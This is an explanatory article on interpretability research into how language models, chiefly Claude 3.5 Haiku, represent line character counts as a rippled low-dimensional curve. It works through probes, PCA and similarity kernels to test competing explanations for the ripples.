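# Character-count manifolds in language models, and whether data statistics explain their ripples

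## The line-breaking task and the tools for seeing a curve in activations

A character-count manifold is a curve in the internal activity of a language model, a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. When the text has lines of a fixed maximum width, the model has to keep track of how long the current line is. Each length, from one character to about 150, has a typical internal state, and these states in order form the curve. (A manifold is a smooth shape of any dimension, and this one has dimension one.) Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, measured the curve in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it twists through about six dimensions, with more bends than a count would seem to need. The extra bends are usually called ripples. Theories of why models arrange quantities in shapes like this work well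 for months and years, but the character count is a harder test, partly because of the task itself.

### What it takes to predict a newline

A model receives text as tokens, chunks of a few characters that are each represented by an integer. The integer for a word like "continent" doesn't show that the word has nine letters. Counting tokens is also a poor way to measure a line, since they vary in length (about 4.5 characters on average). But a lot of training text, including source code, email archives and judicial rulings, breaks its lines at a fixed width. Predicting that text well includes predicting its newlines, and even tiny models learn to do it. Gurnee and colleagues cite work by Michaud and colleagues, who sorted the skills of a 70-million-parameter model into clusters and found newline prediction in fixed-width text among the top 400.

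For a controlled version of the task, Gurnee and colleagues stripped the newlines out of a collection of prose and put new ones in at widths of 15, 20 and so on up to 150 characters, always at the last word boundary that fits. One of their examples is the opening of the Gettysburg Address at width 40:

| Line | Length | Next word | Length had the next word stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four score and seven years ago our | 34 | fathers | 42 |
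| fathers brought forth on this continent, | 40 | a | 42 |
| a new nation, conceived in Liberty, and | 39 | dedicated | 49 |
| dedicated to the proposition that all | 37 | men | 41 |
| men are created equal. | 22 | | |

The *character count* is the number of characters since the last newline, including those of the current token. At the token "all," at the end of the fourth line, it is 37. The *line width*, the most characters any line in this document may hold, is 40, so the *characters remaining* are 3. "Men" needs four, including the space before it, so a newline comes next. If the count were one too low, "men" would seem to fit. The second line is just as tight, since eleven characters remain after "this" and "continent" takes all eleven with its space and comma.

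The character count rises along each line and resets at every newline, while the line width stays the same throughout the document. A token at count 37 in a document of width 60 has 23 characters remaining, and no newline is due. Researchers can easily confuse these quantities too. Gurnee and colleagues report that their early attempts went badly partly because they were looking for a blend of position and line width, which the model doesn't represent cleanly.

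The model must also infer the line width from earlier newlines. Each newline sets a lower bound, because the last word fit, and an upper bound, because the next word didn't. In the Gettysburg passage, the first break leaves every width from 34 to 41 possible, the second narrows that to 40 or 41, and the third doesn't narrow it further. Adding "men" would bring the fourth line to exactly 41 characters, so the passage still doesn't settle whether the line should break before it. Gurnee and colleagues find that Claude 3.5 Haiku puts high probability on the correct newlines by the third line at every width they tried, but they leave open how close the model comes to ideal inference from these bounds.

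Whether to break the line also depends on the length of the next word. The archival version of *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) compares two prompts, both with an implied line width of 50 characters and a last line that stops at character 42. One is about the element with atomic number 50, and "tin" fits because it brings the line to 46 characters. The other is about element 13, and "aluminum" would bring the line to 51, so the correct prediction is a newline.

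### Six terms

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, a network made of a stack of layers. At every token position it carries one long vector, the *residual stream*, which each layer reads from and adds to. In a toy version with three numbers per position, a token might start as (1, 0, 2), a layer might add (0, 3, 0), and the next layer would work from (1, 3, 2). An activation is the value such a vector takes on a particular piece of text.

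A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression, separate from the model, that researchers train to read a quantity from the model's activations. If the second number in the toy vector always equalled a tenth of the character count, a probe would learn to multiply that number by ten and ignore the other two.

Any single activation also reflects the current word, the topic and much else. To reduce these effects, researchers use the *mean activation* for each character count. For a count of 37, this is the average residual-stream vector over all tokens that sit 37 characters into their line. Averaging preserves what the vectors have in common. For example, the average of (1, 3, 2) and (5, 3, 0) is (3, 3, 1), which keeps the shared 3. Over many thousands of tokens, most of the other variation averages out.

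*Dictionary features* come from sparse dictionary learning, a method that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very long list. Each direction in the list is a feature and is active on few inputs. For example, one feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku is active when the current line is roughly 35 to 55 characters long.

The *cosine similarity* of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96, and doubling the length of either vector doesn't change it.

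The last tool is *principal component analysis* (PCA), the standard way of looking at points that have too many dimensions to plot. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, define the first principal component as the direction along which the data vary most, and each later one as the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all those before it. For the four points (−5, 0), (5, 0), (0, −1) and (0, 1), the first component is the horizontal direction, which has 96% of the variance, and a one-dimensional plot would keep only that direction.

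### A readable count on a bent curve

An obvious first step is to fit a linear probe, which estimates the character count as a weighted sum of the residual stream's entries plus a constant. Gurnee and colleagues fitted one after an early layer and got an R² of 0.985, meaning that the probe accounts for 98.5% of the variance in the true character count. They warn against concluding from this that the model stores the count along a straight line, like marks on a ruler, and an example with just five points shows why.

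Suppose a model represents counts 1 to 5 by these vectors:

- count 1: (−4, 2)
- count 2: (−2, −1)
- count 3: (0, −2)
- count 4: (2, −1)
- count 5: (4, 2)

A probe that halves the first number and adds 3 gets every count exactly right, for an R² of 1. Yet the points lie on a parabola. The distance from count 1 to count 5 is about 11.7 going point by point but 8 going directly, and on a straight line the two would be equal. The probe succeeds because the count rises steadily along one direction, and it does not use the points' positions in the other direction.

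A linear probe can also fit well when the curve is far curlier. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) describes word vectors in which each coordinate is a sine or cosine wave along some underlying scale. No single coordinate is a straight-line function of position, but a weighted sum of them can approximate one, as in a Fourier series. For a one-dimensional scale, the squared error of the best linear probe shrinks roughly as one over the number of wave components it can use. A high R² is therefore compatible with a straight line, a gentle arc or a heavily rippled curve, and distinguishing them requires looking at how the points lie relative to each other.

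### From a table of similarities to a set of vectors

"How the points lie relative to each other" has a precise form. Write down the dot product of every pair of vectors and the result is a square table, which mathematicians call the Gram matrix. For the five points above it is:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 20 | 6 | −4 | −10 | −12 |
| **2** | 6 | 5 | 2 | −3 | −10 |
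| **3** | −4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| **4** | −10 | −3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| **5** | −12 | −10 | −4 | 6 | 20 |

This table alone is enough to recover the five vectors up to a rotation or reflection. Turning all five points about the origin by the same angle, or mirroring them, leaves every dot product unchanged, so the table fully determines the shape they form but not its orientation.

We can recover the five points from the table above by finding its eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a table is a list of numbers that, when multiplied by the table, gives the same list times a constant, called the eigenvalue. Multiplying the table by (−4, −2, 0, 2, 4) gives (−160, −80, 0, 80, 160), so that list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 40. The list (2, −1, −2, −1, 2) is another, with eigenvalue 14, and all the other eigenvalues are zero. These two lists are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the five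 points.

In general, as Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, set it out, let *X* be the unknown vectors stacked as rows and *S* = *XX*ᵀ the table of their dot products. Then *S* factors as *U*Λ*U*ᵀ, where the columns of *U* are eigenvectors of length one and Λ holds the eigenvalues. The rows of *U*Λ^½ are a set of vectors with exactly the required dot products. In words: scale each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue, and read off one coordinate per point from each. (A table of distances will do as a starting point too, since a short calculation turns squared distances into dot products.)

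PCA first subtracts the average vector from every point. The coordinates along the principal components are then these same scaled eigenvectors, and the eigenvalues are the amounts of variance. In the example, the average is already zero. The horizontal direction has 40 of the 54 parts of the variance and the bend has the other 14. A table of cosine similarities works the same way, but it contains no lengths, so it gives only the vectors' directions.

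If there isn't room for all the coordinates, we can keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and drop the others. Gurnee and colleagues use the fact that no other set of vectors with that few dimensions reproduces the table with a smaller total squared error. In the example, keeping only the first eigenvector turns the top row from 20, 6, −4, −10, −12 into 16, 8, 0, −8, −16. No entry in the table moves by more than 4, and the points now lie on a straight line, because the discarded eigenvector accounted for the bend. With 150 counts the table is 150 by 150, and keeping six eigenvectors leaves each count with six coordinates.

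### Where the shape might come from

This calculation works on any table of similarities, whatever its source. That generality is convenient for theory, but it makes the ripples harder to explain because quite different explanations lead to the same eigenvectors.

One explanation starts from the statistics of text. Karkada and colleagues study word embedding models, simple predecessors of today's systems that learn one vector per word purely from which words occur near each other. The learned vectors are, to a good approximation, the scaled top eigenvectors of a table of co-occurrence statistics. If the table has a regular pattern, the vectors form a regular shape, which for the months is a circle. Karkada and colleagues propose that rippled curves in large language models have the same origin, and *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other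 symmetries, such as those among musical chords. But a character count isn't a word. "All" is at count 37 in the passage above and could be at 12 in the next document, so the co-occurrence table has no row for "37 characters into the line". The theory has to show whether some other statistic of text can replace the missing row.

Another explanation is that the model has to fit many counts into a few dimensions. To place newlines well, it has to tell neighbouring character counts apart across a long range. If the counts lay on a straight ray with equal gaps, the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1, which transformers handle badly. Giving each count its own direction would avoid that problem but require 150 dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a rippled curve is the best compromise, and that the ripples result from compressing a sharp pattern of similarities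 into a few dimensions.

They also attribute the curve to the way the model uses the count. The model must compare the count with the line width, mostly using linear maps and dot products. If both quantities were single numbers, a linear map could only scale or shift them, and a dot product would just multiply them. The product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line. A linear map can rotate a curve in several dimensions so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width.

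The waves may also be due more to PCA than to the language models. Diaconis and colleagues applied a close relative of PCA to the 2005 votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives and got two clean horseshoes, one for each party. They traced these to two general properties of the data, an underlying left-to-right order and similarities that are informative only at close range. The same effect occurs in neuroscience. Dyer and Kording discuss a paper by Shinn in which signals that are merely smooth, or shifted in time, produce oscillating principal components. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a toy example with a single bell-shaped response, where small differences in timing between neurons are enough to create extra wave-like components. In transformer research, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025)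 notes that even a random walk traces neat looping curves in PCA plots, and treats a turning point in its own plots as meaningful only because a separate measurement agrees with it.

The count curve isn't an artifact of PCA. PCA rotates points and drops coordinates, and neither step can bend a straight line, so a curve that looks bent in the plot is bent in the model. The objection is that if almost any smooth, ordered family of vectors gives wavy components, then waves in a plot aren't evidence for one explanation (the text, the lack of room or the computation) over the other two.

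More specific predictions might distinguish these explanations. The text-statistics theory predicts the size and frequency of each wave from a measured co-occurrence pattern. If the ripples come from a shortage of dimensions, they should change with the number of dimensions available. If they come from comparing the character count with the line width, a model that doesn't make that comparison need not form the same curve. More than one explanation could be true. The text could determine which counts resemble each other, while the shortage of dimensions determines how much of that pattern the model preserves.

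## The character-count curve measured in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The fullest set of measurements comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and any explanation of the ripples has to fit it. Gurnee and colleagues ran the model on prose they had rewrapped at 28 line widths, from 15 to 150 characters, and examined its early layers. They averaged activations into a curve, looked for dictionary features that respond to the count, trained probes, and then altered the count inside the model to see whether its line breaks changed. The results consistently indicate a bent curve, though some are much more relevant to the ripples than others.

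### Six dimensions for 150 averages

For every count from 1 to 150, Gurnee and colleagues took the mean activation at layer 2, and then they ran PCA on the 150 means. In principle, 150 points can spread over 149 dimensions. These nearly fit into six, which hold 95% of the variance. (That is variance among the means. Six dimensions would hold much less of the variance among individual activations.)

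The means look like a helix, the shape of a coil spring, on the first three principal components and trace a more complicated twist on components 4 to 6. A straight line would have variance in only one component and a circular arc in only two, so the variance in the later components shows extra bending.

The bends are also fairly regular. A Fourier mode is a sine or cosine wave of one fixed frequency along the range of counts. On a curve built from Fourier modes, with a sine and a cosine of equal size at each frequency, moving ten counts along is the same rotation wherever you start. Gurnee and colleagues find that Fourier modes explain at most 10% less of the variance in the count curve than an equal number of principal components. Principal components explain the most variance possible for their number, so a gap that small means the curve is close to a sum of waves. They note that the waves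 leave out dilation, the widening of the model's tuning at higher counts. The ends of the range may matter too, since a line of text doesn't wrap around from count 150 to count 1.

### Ten features along the curve

Gurnee and colleagues found the features before they found the curve. They first traced which dictionary features contribute to the newline in the prompt about element 13, where "aluminum" doesn't fit on the line. Two of these features were active on the last word, "called". One seemed to respond to counts of roughly 35 to 55 and the other to counts of roughly 45 to 65. To find similar features, they computed every feature's average activity at each count and kept those whose average varied smoothly and strongly with the count. Ten of the dictionary's 10 million features met these criteria.

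Each of the ten features is active over one range of counts. Neighbouring ranges overlap, so for most counts two features are active, and their relative strength shows where the count falls between their peaks. If the two features active on "called" peak mid-range, at 45 and 55, they are equally strong at count 50, and the one that peaks at 45 is stronger at count 47.

Every feature also has a *decoder*, the direction it adds to the residual stream when it is active. As the count rises, the weighting shifts from one decoder to the next, so their combined vector moves along a path between them. To check how well this path matches the measured curve, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt each activation from the ten features alone, averaged the rebuilt activations at each count, and plotted the averages in the same six dimensions. The rebuilt curve stays close to the original, with mild kinks near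 the decoders. The ten overlapping features and the continuous curve therefore describe the same representation.

The ten features cover ranges of character counts that widen steadily as the count grows. Gurnee and colleagues call this *dilation* and compare it to the perception of number in people and animals, where larger quantities are harder to tell apart. Dilation complicates the theories of ripples. If tuning widens with the count, then the representations of 110 and 120 are more similar than those of 10 and 20, so similarity can't depend only on the difference between two counts.

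Dictionaries of three different sizes gave features with very similar ranges, including the gradual widening, and similar patterns of similarity among the decoders. This matters because dictionary learning has to cut a continuous curve into pieces somewhere, so the features could reflect the dictionary more than the model. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath had raised the possibility that larger dictionaries would cut a curve into more and finer pieces, but that didn't happen here. Gurnee and colleagues hypothesize that the start of the line fixes where the first feature sits, since counts can't go below zero, and that the positions of the other features follow from it. The widening may also come from accumulated error, because a count that adds up estimated token lengths gets less certain with every token.

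Agreement between dictionaries doesn't establish that their features correspond to anything in the model itself. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined this question in several open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). They studied transcoders, which are dictionaries that imitate a transformer's MLP layers, the parts of the network made of units called neurons. When they retrained the transcoders from a different random start, most features changed, and those that reappeared were mostly near-copies of single neurons. They then wrapped *Pride and Prejudice* at widths of 30 to 80 characters and ran it through Google's Gemma 3 4B. Of the eight cleanest count features at layer 20, seven each followed the response of a single neuron. So in Gemma, at least, the overlapping ranges exist in the model's own neurons. Shabalin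 and Piotrowski point out that Gurnee and colleagues didn't compare features with neurons in Haiku.

The features don't depend only on the character count. Gurnee and colleagues show three that all cover roughly 20 to 45 characters. One is active at every line width, one responds more strongly in documents with long lines, and one responds more strongly near the end of the line. Dictionary-learning researchers call this *feature splitting*. Some of the "count" features therefore also carry information about the line width.

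### Probes, errors and ringing

The linear probe from the previous section assumes that the count lies along a single direction. Gurnee and colleagues also trained a probe without that assumption, a logistic classifier with 150 classes, one for each count. It has a weight vector for each count, takes the dot product of each vector with the activation, and turns the 150 results into probabilities. After layer 1, its root mean squared error is 5 characters.

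The linear probe is about as accurate, despite its R² of 0.985. That R² leaves 1.5% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is about 12% of the standard deviation of the counts (the square root of 0.015 is about 0.12). The standard deviation is 43 characters if all counts from 1 to 150 are equally common, and about 33 if every document appears equally often at every width. The typical error is therefore four or five characters.

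That error is large for a task in which one character can decide whether "men" fits on the line. Many line breaks require less precision, though. With three characters remaining and a nine-letter word next, an estimate that is off by five in either direction still gives the right answer. The error also reflects variation that the averaged curve hides, since individual tokens at count 50 overlap with tokens at 45 and 55.

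A linear probe can fit even a heavily rippled curve well, so the extra dimensions may still be useful despite the similar errors. The classifier is also trained to predict the exact count rather than to minimize squared error.

PCA on the classifier's 150 weight vectors gives a similar result to PCA on the means, though six components capture 82% of the variance, compared with 95% for the means. The two percentages needn't match, because a classifier puts weight on directions that separate counts well, and those can differ from the directions in which the means vary most.

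The probes' responses to counts other than their own are more surprising. Each probe responds most strongly near its own count. The response falls off on both sides, more slowly at high counts, and then partly recovers. A plot of all 150 probes against all 150 counts has a strong band along the diagonal and two faint bands on each side of it. Gurnee and colleagues call this *ringing*, after the oscillation that follows a sharp peak in signal processing. They find it in the cosine similarities of the mean activations, the probe weights and the feature decoders. As two counts move apart, their similarity falls from 1 to below zero, then becomes positive again.

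Ringing and ripples are the same structure, seen once in the similarities and once in the coordinates. A made-up curve with four coordinates shows why. Two of its coordinates are the cosine and sine of a slow wave that repeats every 300 characters, so over 150 counts they trace half a circle. The other two are the cosine and sine of a faster wave that repeats every 100 characters, so they go round one and a half times. The faster wave is the ripple. Now the dot product of (cos *a*, sin *a*) and (cos *b*, sin *b*) is cos(*a* − *b*), which means that each wave in the coordinates produces a wave of the same frequency in the similarities. The cosine similarity of two counts then depends on how far apart they are and on how much of the vectors' squared length belongs to the faster wave:

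| Share of the faster wave | Same count | 25 apart | 50 apart | 75 apart | 100 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Half | 1 | 0.43 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Three quarters | 1 | 0.22 | −0.63 | 0 | 0.63 |

With the ripple, similarity is negative at a distance of 50 and positive again at 100, instead of only falling as distance grows. The eigenvector method from the previous section can also reconstruct the rippled curve from the ringing similarities alone.

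The rebound is more informative than the negative values, which appear whatever the shape. If a set of vectors has an average of zero, the dot products in each row of its table sum to zero, so some must be negative. For the five points on a parabola in the previous section, the top row was 20, 6, −4, −10, −12, which falls below zero and never rises again.

Gurnee and colleagues also trained separate probes after layers 0, 1, 2 and 3 to see how the ringing changes, and compared the similarity profiles around counts 30, 60, 90 and 120. With each layer the central peak gets narrower and the rings get higher. The made-up curve shows the same changes when its faster wave becomes dominant. Similarity at a distance of 25 drops from 0.87 to 0.22, while similarity at a distance of 100 climbs from −0.50 to 0.63.

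*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* interprets the narrower peak as an improvement, because it helps the model estimate the count, and the higher rings as the expected result of fitting a sharper profile into few dimensions. The trend across layers is consistent with the explanation that the rings come from having too few dimensions, but it is weak evidence for that explanation over the others, because a sharper peak and higher rings can occur together in any curve built from a few waves, whatever produced the waves. The trend also complicates an explanation based on text statistics, since the profile changes between layers while the text stays the same. Anyone who derives the profile from the text has to specify which layer it describes or explain how the layers change it.

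### Changing the count inside the model

Researchers can read a character count from Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations, but the model might not use that count. To find out, Gurnee and colleagues ran two tests in which they changed the activations and measured the effect on the model's predictions.

In the ablation test, the researchers deleted the count subspace at a single early layer by setting to zero the part of each activation that lies along the top principal components of the count means. For comparison, they deleted a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. They measured the damage by the increase in *loss*, which is higher when the model gives lower probability to the token that actually comes next. Deleting the count subspace had a large effect only where the next token was a newline.

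Deleting the six-dimensional count subspace could remove other information along with the count, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, because models often store unrelated features in overlapping directions. They consider the risk smaller here because the count subspace is active on most tokens, which leaves less room for other features. The result also suggests this, since predictions of ordinary words would have worsened too if the subspace held much that mattered for them.

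The substitution test is more precise because it leaves the subspace in place and changes only which count the activation represents. It subtracts the mean activation for a token's true count from the token's activation, then adds the mean for a different count. As a made-up example with three numbers, suppose tokens at count 42 average (3, 3, 1) and tokens at count 30 average (2, 5, 1). An activation of (4, 2, 6) at count 42 then becomes (3, 4, 6). Anything particular to that token, such as the large third number, is unchanged.

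Gurnee and colleagues applied this to the aluminum prompt, where the line has to break at 42 characters. If the count were 30, the word would bring the line to only 39 characters, well within the width of 50, and the model should write it. They tried a range of substitute counts, making the change at three adjacent early layers and on the last two words, "also called". They always set the count for "also" six characters lower to keep the two positions consistent. They did this once with the entire mean vectors and once with only the part inside the six-dimensional subspace, which was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

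Together the two tests are good evidence that Haiku bases its line breaks on this subspace, but they are much weaker evidence about the ripples. Substitution moves the activation from one point on the curve to another, and it would work just as well if the points lay on a straight line. Deleting the subspace removes the gentle bends and the tight ones together. Testing the ripples would require flattening the twist in components 4 to 6, leaving the first three unchanged, and checking whether the model's line breaks became less accurate.

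### High counts come only from wide lines

Averaging over many tokens removes what varies independently of the count. In this dataset the line width doesn't, because a count of 100 can occur only in a document whose lines are at least 100 characters wide. The higher the count, the narrower the range of conditions behind its mean:

| Count | Line widths that reach it | Characters remaining |
|---|---|---|
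| 10 | 28 (15 to 150) | 5 to 140 |
| 50 | 21 (50 to 150) | 0 to 100 |
| 100 | 11 (100 to 150) | 0 to 50 |
| 148 | 1 (150) | 2 |

The mean for count 148 is therefore also the mean for the position two characters before the end of a 150-character line. Some of the curve's shape at high counts could reflect the line width or how close the line's end is, and dilation grows over the same counts.

At layer 2 the mixing is probably small. Gurnee and colleagues report that the model represents the line width only on the newline tokens, and the features that detect an approaching line end appear about a third of the way through the model. But there is some mixing, since two of the three split features respond differently depending on the line width or on how near the line's end is.

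Using a single line width would remove part of the problem. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which adapts the experiment to open models, wraps 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, so every count comes from the same documents. But the number of characters remaining is then always 150 minus the count, so the means can't separate the two quantities. Separating them would require computing a curve for each of several widths and comparing the curves.

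The wrapped prose is also more uniform than much of the fixed-width text in training data. Every document keeps one width throughout, whereas real files can change width partway or contain links, footnotes and similar elements that follow other rules. Gurnee and colleagues list such cases among those they didn't study.

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers can't repeat these measurements on it, but they can look for the same curve in other models. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) describes a low-dimensional helix for the character count in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Shabalin and Piotrowski find a smooth spiral in Gemma 3 4B, but at layers 18 to 22 out of 34. Haiku already has its helix in its early layers, whereas in Gemma's early layers the averages look more like a line with its far end squashed together.

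## Why a curve squeezed into few dimensions ripples

The ripples in Haiku's character-count curve may not need an explanation specific to text. Gurnee and colleagues start from a table of similarities in which each point resembles only its neighbours, reduce it to a few dimensions, and get a rippled curve on which the similarity between points rises and falls with distance. They do this both with algebra and by simulating forces between points, without using a language model in either case.

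### Twelve points on a circle

In the algebraic version, 150 unit vectors represent points on a circle. Each vector is similar to those of nearby points and at right angles to all the others, which is easy to arrange in 150 dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues then keep only the top five eigenvectors of the matrix of similarities, and ringing appears.

A made-up version with 12 points is small enough to check by hand. The points are arranged like the hours on a clock, and each has similarity 1 with itself, 0.5 with the hour on either side and 0 with the other nine. A rule like this, which gives the similarity of two points from the distance between them, is a *similarity kernel*. In the table of similarities, the row for 12 o'clock, starting with itself, is 1, 0.5, then nine zeros, then 0.5. Each later hour's row is the previous row moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping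 round to the front. A table with this pattern is *circulant*.

The eigenvectors of a circulant table are waves. Take a wave that goes through *m* full cycles around the clock, so that its value at hour *j* is cos(30°*mj*). Multiplying the table by this wave adds up, for each hour, the wave's value there and half its value at each neighbour:

cos(30°*mj*) + ½ cos(30°*m*(*j* − 1)) + ½ cos(30°*m*(*j* + 1)) = (1 + cos 30°*m*) · cos(30°*mj*)

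The right-hand side is the original wave times the constant 1 + cos(30°*m*), so the wave is an eigenvector with that eigenvalue. The sine wave of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue, so the waves come in pairs. The exceptions are *m* = 0, where the wave is constant, and *m* = 6, where it alternates between 1 and −1.

| Cycles around the clock | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
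| Eigenvalue | 2 | 1.87 | 1.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Number of eigenvectors | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

These eigenvalues are the *discrete Fourier transform* of the kernel, meaning the sizes of the waves that add up to it. A different kernel would change these sizes but not the waves themselves, so any kernel on a circle gives wavy coordinates.

### Dropping the fast waves

Keeping five dimensions means keeping the constant, the one-cycle pair and the two-cycle pair. Scaling each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue, as before, puts hour *j* at

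(0.41, 0.56 cos 30°*j*, 0.56 sin 30°*j*, 0.5 cos 60°*j*, 0.5 sin 60°*j*).

Every point has now lost 27% of its squared length, and the cosine similarities have changed too:

| Dimensions kept | 1 hour apart | 2 hours | 3 hours | 4 hours | 5 hours | 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.63 | 0.03 | −0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.27 | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
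| 3 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.02 | −0.21 | −0.30 |

In five dimensions, the similarity drops below zero at three hours and is positive again at five. All the waves peak together at distance zero. Further out, the peaks of some meet the troughs of others. The full set cancels exactly from two hours on, but without the fast waves, the slow ones no longer cancel. The same effect in signal processing is called the Gibbs phenomenon, where a sharp edge built from too few waves overshoots and wobbles.

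Three dimensions are too few for a rebound, because only one slow wave is left. Seven dimensions give more rings than five, but shallower ones. Widening the kernel, to a similarity of 2/3 at one hour and 1/3 at two hours, shrinks the rebound at six hours in five dimensions from 0.15 to 0.06. A sharper kernel therefore gives higher rings, as Gurnee and colleagues find across Haiku's first layers.

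The extra waves mostly give neighbouring points on the curve more room. The angle between adjacent hours is 24° in three dimensions, 40° in five and 51° in seven, compared with 60° when every dimension is available. Angles matter in a transformer because it repeatedly rescales its vectors to a standard length. After rescaling, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, even an infinite straight ray covers at most 180°, so 150 counts along it would be about 1.2° apart on average. A curve that winds back and forth can be much longer while staying at the same distance from the origin.

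A PCA plot shows the extra winding. PCA subtracts the average, which removes the constant coordinate, so a three-dimensional plot of the clock would use the one-cycle pair and one wave of the two-cycle pair. The curve would go around once while rising and falling twice, like the rim of a saddle.

### Points that attract and repel

The second model produces a similar shape without eigenvectors. Gurnee and colleagues place 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and number them in a ring. Each point attracts the six points before it and the six after it, and repels all the others. At each step, the points move a little, friction slows them, and the simulation puts them back on the sphere. Gurnee and colleagues chose an attractive zone of six to match the error of the Haiku probes, which was about five characters. The points settle into a rippled loop, and the table of their dot products has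 two rings.

By a standard result in geometry, at most 12 vectors in six dimensions can all have dot products of zero or less with one another. Taking every seventh point of the 100 gives 14 points that all repel each other, so at least two of them must have a positive dot product. Some positive similarity must therefore remain outside the attractive zone, either just beyond it, as a wider central peak, or further away, as a ring.

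Gurnee and colleagues also found that narrowing the attractive zone or adding dimensions makes the loop curlier, with more ringing. Adding dimensions gives the clock more rings too, though lower ones. As the number of points grows and the zone becomes relatively narrower, the loop approaches a space-filling curve, winding so tightly that it passes close to every point of the sphere. In three dimensions, the loop looks like the seam of a baseball, which also goes round once while rising and falling twice. Gurnee and colleagues note that other researchers' plots of colours by hue, dates of the year and years of the 20th century have this shape, and they find it themselves in Haiku's representations of row and column numbers in tables.

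The simulation is less conclusive than the algebra because it finds an arrangement that small movements don't improve, and there may be better ones. It sometimes gets stuck in a poor arrangement, especially in three dimensions, where a loop on the sphere's surface would have to cross itself to untangle. The usual remedy is to widen the attractive zone and then narrow it again.

The force formula in the appendix also doesn't match the description. It multiplies the attraction by 1 − (*d* − 1)/2, where *d* is how far apart two points are in the numbering. That factor is 1 for adjacent points, 0.5 at a distance of two, zero at three, and negative from four to six, which turns the attraction into repulsion. Unless the formula has a misprint, the attractive zone in the simulation is much narrower than six. The argument about 14 points would still hold, since a narrower zone only means that more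 points repel each other.

Moving every point on the clock forward by one hour rotates the one-cycle pair by 30° and the two-cycle pair by 60°, so a single linear map slides the whole curve along itself. The loops from the force simulation generally have no such map, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. Haiku's curve does have one, and Haiku uses it to compare the character count with the line width. Crowding alone can therefore explain why the curve bends, but not why the bends are so regular.

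### Ringing as interference

Gurnee and colleagues also describe ringing in terms of dictionary features. A model can store more features than it has dimensions (*superposition*), but then the features' directions can't all be at right angles, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others (*interference*). With unlimited dimensions, the model could give its count features directions that don't overlap, but in a few dimensions, the similarity table gets a wider central band with ringing on either side.

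This describes the same cause in another way, by reading the same table of similarities as a list of errors. On the five-dimensional clock, for example, a probe for 12 o'clock responds to 6 o'clock with 0.15, where the original table has 0.

Such errors needn't do much harm. When Haiku compares counts with line widths, it passes the scores through a softmax, which converts them into shares that grow exponentially with the score. Gurnee and colleagues think this protects the model from the rings. If the scores were ten times the cosine similarities on the five-dimensional clock, for example, the correct hour would get about 5,000 times the share of the opposite hour but only about 10 times the share of each adjacent hour. The wider central band would then be the more serious problem.

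### Earlier sightings

Researchers had predicted and seen ripples before anyone measured a character-count manifold. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Chris Olah and Josh Batson asked how a small network would compress features that lie on a circle. Each training example has a random angle and activates only the features within a fixed distance of it. They varied that distance and were most interested in the network's tendency to break the circle into discrete units. They called the results extremely preliminary and suspected that the pattern at the smallest distance was a failure of training. Gurnee and colleagues credit this note with predicting the ripples.

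Olah and Batson had in mind InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) described neurons in this network that respond to curved lines. Each has a preferred orientation and responds less as the curve turns away from it, and together they cover all orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used dictionary learning to find more detectors in the gaps between them. Gurnee and colleagues credit her with observing the predicted ripples in a later post.

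*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) re-examined these neurons using a dictionary whose entries are small groups of directions instead of single directions. It found that the curve detectors all read from one continuous curve, and that this curve has additional Fourier modes. Orientation is cyclic, so the circle model fits it better than it fits a count. InceptionV1 learned from images, so ripples can arise without text training, although images have statistical regularities of their own.

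A token's position in a prompt is a closer analogue of the character count. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learns a separate vector for each of 1,024 positions and adds it to the vector for the token there. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found that in the smallest version, three dimensions hold about 90% of the variance among these 768-entry vectors, and the positions form a helix in those dimensions. He plotted nine GPT-2 models, and all but the largest, gpt2-xl, have a clear helix. Someone else had already noticed that the cosine similarity between position vectors rises and falls periodically.

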